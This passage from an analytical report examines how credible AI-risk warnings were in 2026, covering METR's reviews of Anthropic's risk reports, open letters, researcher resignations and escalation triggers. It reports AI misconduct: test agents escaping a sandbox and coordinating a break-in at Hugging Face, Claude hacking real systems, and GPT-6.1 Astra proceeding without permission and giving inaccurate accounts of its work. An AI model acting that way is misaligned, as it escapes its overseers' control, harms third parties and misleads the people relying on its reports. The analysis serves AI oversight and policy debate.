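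The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. This makes sense because a laboratory gains little from a lie that its competitor will soon discover. But it also makes early warnings harder to believe, since the laboratory with the most advanced model will often see a danger first, when its rivals have nothing similar to test. The laboratory can reduce this problem by letting a rival, or an evaluator the rival trusts, test the model directly.

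Verification lets rivals trust a warning, but they may still need an agreement that binds all of them before any will act on it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed creates. In the model, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common limit on research spending would stretch it to 69 months. In September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit. The accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

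### Do AI companies exaggerate the danger?

Critics charge that frightening talk advertises the product and, separately, that it helps large companies get rules that suit them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) makes the second charge. It argues that stories of catastrophe can support licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures, which may keep out small developers and open-source competitors, depending on how governments design them. It says such stories also draw attention away from who owns the data and who gets the profits. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) more bluntly calls the fears "manufactured concerns".

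Anthropic has tried to shape regulation. It shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. A company exaggerating danger to win strict rules would be unlikely to ask for that. However, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's AI safety law, SB 53, than the one that passed, and in June 2026 he publicly called for the government to have the power to block releases. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

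Companies also have strong reasons to play down danger, because an alarming fault can delay a release, frighten customers and invite lawsuits. Calvin pointed to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from that letter. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought racing directly increases lobbying for deregulation. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* accuses the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic of marginalising people who warn of extinction, which is nearly the opposite of The Blaze's complaint.

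The disagreement over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is a good test because an outside group, METR, measured it too. In May 2026, METR found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later report, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In November, days after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before, the company judged that its new model had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argued that Anthropic could not say this with confidence, given METR's figures.

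In each of these cases, the outside check found Anthropic too reassuring, partly because METR was checking risk reports. In a risk report, a company argues that its risk is acceptable, so its mistakes will tend to understate that risk. Nobody has checked executives' speeches about the distant future in the same way, and exaggeration would be easiest there.

Anthropic does not always choose the more flattering account, either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological weapons had had a gap for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for its voluntary admissions, provided that it had not left out the worst ones.

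Companies can gain both by talking about the enormous power of future AI and by describing the faults of today's products as minor. The evidence fits this mixed pattern better than it fits general exaggeration. A listener should therefore discount a company's unverifiable predictions of catastrophe and its reassurances about its own models, but needs other evidence to judge whether the danger is real. A tobacco company's interest in denying that cigarettes cause cancer made its denials worthless, but the evidence about cancer came from elsewhere.

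### What METR could check

METR's October 2026 review shows what an outsider can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company was wrong.

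Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

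The difference matters because a safety argument that depends on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the difference.

Some examples that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. For METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. The harsh verdict is good evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress criticism in this case, but the veto means outsiders can't know whether other reviews went unpublished.

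The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company. Some evidence will stay private because it could help attackers or competitors. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how much they are taking on trust.

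Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering records for METR in August, staff found a fourth incident in a set of records the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

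The Blaze disputes METR's independence because METR grew out of an organisation led by Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's, and because several of its staff have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that it isn't protecting a friend, but they don't address the suspicion that both organisations exaggerate the danger because they share a worldview. A reviewer who began as a sceptic would be more convincing on that point. METR was partly such a reviewer on the pace of research because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration. He was puzzled that METR's finding changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting much the same thing for months. The theory of cheap talk could explain this, although METR also published new data, which may have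 persuaded some people.

Outside checking takes time. On 5 November, almost four months after the date its review covers, METR published its view that the July models might have crossed the warning threshold. METR estimates that AI time horizons double in about the same time. If people wait for a review before believing a company's warning, the time it takes adds to the response lag.

### How an insider can make a warning checkable

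The researcher with the four odd test runs works for a company that could gain or lose from the result, so colleagues, rivals and regulators may wonder about the researcher's motives. The most useful thing to share is the full test: the sandbox, the instructions, the model version and the rule for deciding what counts as using the password. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the test, and other laboratories can try it on their own models.

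The researcher should also say how many runs a fair check needs. If the model uses the password in 2% of runs, it has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in another 200 runs, but only a 33% chance in 20. A manager who sees nothing in 20 runs has therefore learned very little.

The complete record matters as much as the alarming results, including the 196 runs in which nothing happened and any other scenarios the team tried and dropped. If only this one of 20 scenarios produced anything odd, people need to know that before they decide how worried to be. Leaving it out might make this warning stronger, but it would give people good reason to distrust the team's next one.

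When the details of a warning are too dangerous or confidential to share, a researcher can use a cryptographic hash to prove later what they knew and when. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a document. Changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string. The researcher gives the string to a trusted colleague now and reveals the document when it is safe, and anyone can then confirm that the two match. A short document needs some random characters added, or people could guess its contents and test their guesses. The hash doesn't show that the warning was right, and someone could record 20 contradictory warnings and reveal only the one that came true. Numbering the warnings and promising to reveal all of them prevents this.

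If an evaluator already works inside the company, staff may be able to tell the evaluator which records to request, without sending anything outside. This avoids much of the legal risk of a leak, provided the company's rules allow staff to speak to the evaluator. It also lets outsiders confirm the evidence without having to trust the researcher.

Finally, the researcher should disclose any equity, job offer or rivalry that might affect the warning, and ask someone with the opposite interest, such as the manager responsible for releasing the model on time, to check the evidence. If that manager reruns the test and agrees that the release should wait, nobody can easily attribute the warning to ambition or excessive worry.

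## What AI warnings from 2019 to 2026 show about timing

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to judge by what happened next. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly fluent paragraphs of English, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Its main evidence for this risk was the quality of the writing. Some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

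OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 came several years early, since machine-written text did not flood the internet until much better programs arrived. But the warning delayed the full release of only one program, by nine months, and such a small precaution is worth taking even if the danger is unlikely. The damage to reputations lasted longer, as critics still cite GPT-2 as a harmless program that AI researchers called too dangerous to release. They rarely mention that OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda, not the end of the world.

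In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It argued that AI was starting to match people at general tasks and that not even its makers could reliably control it. It called on laboratories to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, and on governments to impose the pause if companies refused. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

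In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign because it included no date or request for specific action, but for the same reason people could easily do nothing about it.

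People have used models far more powerful than GPT-4 for years without a catastrophe, so the halt that the 2023 letter called for was not needed to prevent an immediate disaster (which the letter had not predicted). The preparation it called for was a better idea. More than three years later, over a thousand AI employees wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development. The letter came early enough for people to build some of these tools, but few used the time.

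### A search for failed predictions

A writer who shares AI safety researchers' worries looked for predictions of doom by dates that had since passed, which critics often say the researchers have made. None of the articles and posts the writer checked cited one. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter, and nobody supplied a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false. The search followed a conference in December 2024 where the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that the researchers had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. Critics had also accused Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, of crying wolf, but he said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't fail until 2043.

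The search found proposed rules that would have applied to weak models. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, said that models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 calculations might pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. It wanted outside audits, strict security, and the withdrawal of any model whose developers couldn't prove it trustworthy. GPT-3 had passed the lower figure in 2020, and Meta had already released a model above it for public download. The computing power used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold ten times too low would take effect about a year and a half too early.

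The writer correctly argued that a proposed threshold is not a prediction. A safeguard can be worth having even if most of the models it covers are harmless. But proposing to withdraw a whole class of models implies that they are fairly dangerous, and listeners will remember that implication when the models turn out to be ordinary.

The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the writer's followers were on the worried side. The test was also strict, since it counted only specific claims that had already failed. One reader complained that a popular account made laboratory experiments sound like escapes, but others disagreed about whether its posts were misleading. Yudkowsky could not fail the test because he had repeatedly refused to give dates. The result is good evidence against the charge that researchers kept naming dates for doomsday, but it doesn't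 show that their warnings were well judged. The writer also said that if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, critics may fairly say that the whole movement raised a false alarm.

### The break-in and the letter

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when some of them escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Early reports described two models. By September the public knew that hundreds of agents had exchanged thousands of messages to coordinate the attack, according to Denver7's *AI industry leaders warn of existential threat*. OpenAI paused the testing while it strengthened its sandbox. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and he was a little surprised more people hadn't reacted the same way.

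About a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures by 29 July and 1,386 by September. The signatories wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society might then need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

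The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thought this was one of the main reasons so many people signed (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The letter also used the word "pacing" instead of the more contentious "pause" and "shutdown", and did not spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was or whether the time to act had come.

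The cost-loss rule shows why this request could unite people who disagreed. Suppose a long pause would cost 50 and avert half of a loss of 1,000. The pause is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10%. Preparing the tools costs only 1. If the danger is real, and clear evidence of it arrives in time, having the tools ready will be worth 450, which is the 500 averted minus the 50 that the pause costs. Preparing them is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.2%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 9% would both reject a pause today but should want the tools.

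The weak point is the assumption that clear evidence will arrive in time. The letter did not specify what evidence would justify using the tools, and its signatories might not have agreed on this.

The letter's signatories already disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter mostly for creating common knowledge. Each signatory made it easier for the others to show concern.

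Andrew Trask counted the signatures on the letter's website and compared them with the numbers of employees listed on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 96% of these employees had not signed, though some may never have seen the letter. The signatories included senior people such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so it is less likely that the signatories were simply the most easily alarmed people in three large companies.

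Criticism came from both sides. Mowshowitz supported the letter but would have been more explicit about the threat to human survival. Some signatories worried that the tools could become a needless barrier or favour a few large companies over smaller ones, as Shivam reported in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down. Some news reports ignored it too. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* described the letter as a call for the government to help slow the release of advanced models. The careful wording persuaded the signatories, who had read it, but many others heard only that AI researchers wanted to slow down.

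### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Coxon announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he worked before, was acting responsibly. In an interview that Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί* summarises in Greek, he said AI was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which events could be out of control by the end of 2027.

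Coxon's warning was mostly a forecast about incentives. He based it on the progress he had watched, the fears his colleagues expressed in private, and the recent incidents, and he published no new test results. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners.

His requests were less definite. According to a Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he thought that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a pace. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He also urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of telling themselves it would all happen anyway.

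Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. This answered the charge that he was exaggerating to raise Anthropic's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. The posts drew more than 115 million views by the next evening.

Coxon's central claim was unusually easy to check because it was about what his colleagues believed. Less than an hour and a half after he posted it, Evan Hubinger, who leads part of Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. Over the next two days, several current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said much the same. They confirmed that many people building AI were afraid, not that AI will kill everyone. Still, these people had seen unreleased models, and outsiders could no longer assume that only Coxon was afraid.

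### More than 10%, but low for now

Hubinger wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. He then added that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Financial Express (2026) printed both statements.

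Hubinger's low rating for present models is consistent with his 10% figure, because he expected most of the danger to come from systems that nobody had built yet. The rating is relevant to whether Anthropic should keep selling its present models, while the 10% figure is relevant to whether anyone should build their successors and to measures that take years to prepare.

Many people heard only part of this. The Hinternet's *On Doomerism* attributed the 10% estimate to Coxon. It also compared his deadline to a 2018 tweet shared by the climate activist Greta Thunberg, which some readers took to mean that humanity had until 2023 to solve climate change. In 2023, opponents pointed out that everyone was still here. Opponents could use Coxon's words against him in the same way in 2030, even though he said only that AI could kill everyone by then and gave no probability.

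Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but declined to put a number on the risk. He said a single figure made it sound like a roll of the dice, when the danger would be very low if people made the right choices and might be even higher than Hubinger's estimate if they made the wrong ones. He was right that the risk depends on how people respond, but he could have given a probability for each case.

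### Why insiders had not spoken sooner

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine current and former insiders, including Coxon, and asked what had taken them so long. Some of them had already spoken up. The heads of their companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. In September, employees began giving their own estimates in blunt language and under their own names.

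Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but chose careful phrases in the press to sound sensible. Because of this strategic caution, people outside the companies could not tell how worried the insiders were. In February another Anthropic safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned to study poetry, with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". But the letter blamed AI, biological weapons and a series of other crises, so readers could not easily tell from it what his colleagues thought about AI.

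Another explanation is that worried employees thought they had no better choice. Coxon described an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described colleagues who were terrified of the systems they were building but believed that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Companies that agreed to hold back together could also face prosecution under antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Benton joined METR, hoping to make the companies' work more visible to outsiders.

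People can also talk themselves out of a fear. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who did much of the research on which modern AI depends, says he did this himself. In *Bengio* (2026), an open letter to other researchers, he wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that somebody would fix the problem first. ChatGPT changed his mind in late 2022.

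Money may have mattered too. Mills pointed out that earlier researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after receiving their shares. Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to such suspicions by saying he would gladly give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Nobody can check whether he would, but Coxon had already given up his Anthropic shares.

Speaking up earlier would probably have done some good inside the companies, where people could have compared their private estimates. It's less clear that the public would have listened, because before July an employee who said that AI might escape human control could cite only laboratory experiments.

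### Oversight or alarm

Computer security specialists saw a more familiar problem in the same incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said that the recent incidents had generally been security failures, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried, because 10,000 agents working together can keep probing a system until they find a way through. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, concluded that these experts wanted tighter oversight rather than panic. Their companies had joined more than 100 organisations in an August letter calling for collective defence against AI attacks.

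Dinaburg and Coxon disagreed less than it seemed, because Dinaburg was talking about the agents that had already broken into systems and Coxon was talking about what their successors might do. Better sandboxes are worth having on either view. But a company might improve its sandboxes, announce that it had dealt with the July incident, and keep building stronger models at the same speed.

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing for a slowdown. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then having the companies agree on safety standards with the government present. Altman and Musk supported him. Amodei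 told CBS that the situation was a warning sign but not a reason to panic or shut everything down.

The later a slowdown starts, the harder it is to gain an extra year. Suppose AI's abilities double every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, and that the critical level is eight doublings away, though nobody knows the real number. Companies would reach it in about 29 months. To add a year, they would have to cut the rate of progress by 29%, lengthening the doubling time to 5.1 months. If they waited until only four doublings remained, they would have to cut the rate by 45%, and with two doublings left, by more than 60%.

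The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that competition made the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry lead the response. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared his evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to voluntary monitoring, whether or not Amodei is sincere and whether or not companies exaggerate danger for profit.

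Others opposed a slowdown altogether. President Trump said it would let China catch up, and on 14 September dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". China's foreign ministry called the American executives' appeals fearmongering. The security consultant John Strand said in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that such appeals had little effect while the two most powerful countries had enormous incentives to keep going. The July letter had given much the same reason for asking the US government to organise an international effort.

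### Bengio asks researchers to leave

On 8 October Bengio went further and urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the companies' argument that they had to reach self-improving AI before China or a less responsible competitor did. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

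Bengio disclosed that he had an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that develops an alternative kind of AI and wants to hire such people. He also acknowledged that employees have a good reason to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public.

A walkout could make the companies worse at noticing danger. Suppose a team has four people willing to escalate a warning, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting a particular fault. At least one of them will spot it 94% of the time. If three of them leave, that falls to 50%. But a company that can't hire enough safety researchers may have to delay its models, and those who leave can speak more freely. Which effect is larger depends on whether the company listens to its safety staff, so someone whose objections have delayed a release has more reason to stay than someone whose reports are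 ignored.

A threat to resign works only while the company needs the researcher. As AI does more of the research, the company will lose less when a researcher leaves, so a mass departure would probably have more effect now than in two years. Researchers who stay would lose influence for the same reason.

By November, Bengio expected trouble sooner than he had before the Hugging Face incident, and he was calling for an urgent stop to developing more capable systems. He told CBS News that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

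### What followed

Coxon's posts reached the front pages within days. Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online* reports 153 million views in 36 hours, though views don't show how many people were persuaded. One social media user complained that Time had already run a "doomer" cover three years earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared this reaction in 2023, but it did not stop the subject from dominating the news. Standart's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив* reports that 42 members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, called the situation an emergency in an open letter.

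Some governments responded quickly. On 16 September Canada and Germany announced C$300 million for LawZero, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she would invite the largest AI laboratories to talks. A week later Bengio addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave similar speeches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began setting up a standards body. In late September OpenAI also shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in its alignment tests.

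The US Congress passed none of the AI bills before it. Representative Sara Jacobs told KPBS for *AI industry leaders’ calling for more regulations sparks national debate* (2026) that federal law contained basically no AI safeguards. One of her bills would have the national laboratories check AI systems for nuclear dangers. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Amodei opposed a complete ban because it would give up AI's medical benefits, according to Long Yue's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. By December members had made three broader proposals, but most measures in the strongest one would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

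AI was a newly prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which was the subject of Coxon's warning. Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that strong legislation had become much more likely. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters had listened to the people who warned of extinction.

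No one can say how much of the response in September came from the warnings and how much from the incidents. Coxon said the Hugging Face break-in had helped prompt his warning. The week he resigned, Anthropic published its analysis of a fourth break-in by its own models. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the start of the AGI era, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" a few days before Coxon's posts. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* attributed the alarm to both the resignations and the break-in.

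Two earlier months allow a rough comparison. In February, before any incident like the one at Hugging Face, a safety researcher left Anthropic with a grave warning, and no comparable wave of statements followed. In July, the break-in became public, and Altman was surprised that so few people shared his reaction. The largest response came in September, when people had both a vivid incident and a blunt insider to explain what it might mean. This suggests that incidents and warnings strengthen each other, but the February letter was also much vaguer than Coxon's, and AI had become more capable by September.

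The July letter supplied wording that Amodei and von der Leyen later used, which the break-in could not have done by itself. Amodei called his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and von der Leyen offered to support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier". The employees had chosen that phrase in July, when they were asking only for the means to slow down later.

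## Escalating in steps, with triggers set in advance

A single researcher can also escalate gradually, as the AI industry did between July and September, by taking small steps on weak evidence and leaving larger ones until the evidence is stronger.

### When to go up a step

The cost-loss rule compares warning with silence. To compare one step with the next, number the steps in order of cost. If everything up to step k costs C_k and averts a share e_k of the loss L, someone who stops there expects to lose C_k + p(1 − e_k)L. Going up from step k − 1 is worthwhile if it makes that figure smaller, which happens when

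p > (C_k − C_(k−1)) / ((e_k − e_(k−1))L)

The probability of harm has to exceed the extra cost of the step divided by the extra loss it averts.

The table applies this to the model with the stray password, which might do $1 billion of damage. All the numbers are invented. The costs include staff time, delays and the risk to the researcher's career.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss averted, a year ahead | Threshold | Extra loss averted, a month ahead | Threshold |
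|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | $0.2m | $200m | 0.1% | $150m | 0.13% |
| Outside evaluator | $2m | $200m | 1% | $20m | 10% |
| Public statement | $10m | $200m | 5% | $50m | 20% |
| Call for a halt | $60m | $300m | 20% | $400m | 15% |

With a year to go, a researcher who thinks the probability is 3% should go to an evaluator but not to the public. If researchers had to either take all four steps or stay silent, the threshold for acting would be 8%. A researcher at 3% would then say nothing, giving up an expected gain of about $10 million from the first two steps. A researcher at 12% would call for a halt, which is $24 million worse on average than stopping at the public statement.

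A shorter lead time raises some thresholds and lowers others. An evaluator needs weeks to get access and run tests, so with a month to go that step averts much less damage and its threshold rises tenfold. The halt averts more, because the gentler steps now prevent less. The public statement now has a higher threshold than the halt, so it is never the best place to stop. Together, the public statement and the halt cost $70 million and avert $450 million in damage, so the threshold for taking both is about 16%. At 3%, the researcher should now go no further than the internal report. At 17%, the researcher should call for a halt, which would have been premature with a year to go.

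That last result assumes somebody can order a halt within days. If nobody can, and the call averts only $40 million, its threshold is 150%, which is higher than any probability can be. Whether a late call for a halt is worth making could therefore depend on the emergency orders in the draft SAFE AI Act.

The table also assumes that each step works. If the manager ignores the report, the evaluator could also avert the damage that the report would have averted. If that raises the damage the evaluator could avert from $200 million to $400 million, the evaluator is worth approaching at a probability of 0.5%. If the manager instead reruns the test and finds an innocent explanation, the researcher has a reason to lower the probability, which weakens the case for approaching the evaluator.

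The researcher should decide beforehand how long to wait for an answer. For example, the manager has nine days to reply if the release is 21 days away, an evaluator needs ten days to repeat the test, and the company needs two days to postpone. If there isn't time to take the steps one after another, the researcher has to start them together.

### Choosing the trigger before the test

A trigger is an observation that a team agrees in advance to answer with a specific action. Suppose the team expects a safe model to use a stray password about once in 200 runs and a dangerous model to use one about six times in 200. Before testing, it agrees to delay the release if it sees four or more uses. This trigger would catch about 85% of dangerous models and delay about 2% of safe ones. If the team sees four uses and then decides the threshold should have been seven, the new threshold would miss about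 60% of dangerous models.

A written trigger makes that kind of drift visible. Like Grace's fire alarms, it also makes speaking up less embarrassing, since the person who does so is only doing what everyone agreed to.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend observable triggers. They suggest that governments reconsider any plan based on slow progress once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. The first trigger would be fairly easy to check. The second would be harder, because companies would have to agree on how to measure automation and be willing to share the results. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late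 2020s.

### How company triggers fail

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability. The company will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards that do so even during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, executives can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

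The word "sufficiently" makes OpenAI's standard for High unclear. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard "super vague" and said nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. A trigger needs definite conditions for both stopping and resuming, or people under pressure to release a model will decide what counts as safe after they have seen the results.

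Companies can also rewrite their triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both commitments to halt development and plans to update the policies as common elements. In the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic's early policies contained commitments to pause, but the company replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports in its February 2026 rewrite, as Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*.

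Revising a policy doesn't always weaken it, and a bad trigger should change. A company could show good faith by still applying the old rules to any model already in testing.

In August 2026 one of OpenAI's triggers did lead to action. Internal tests suggested that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, and on 7 August the company paused work on the model until it had stricter security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The pause came weeks after the break-in, so the framework may not have been the only reason for it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by then because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

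### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also described a trade-off in which training a model not to give up on hard tasks can make it push past obstacles its designers put there on purpose.

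This is a good example of a warning that worked at the lowest level of escalation. The tests came before the release, and the testers could reach someone with the power to stop it. But Jain gave no figure for the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

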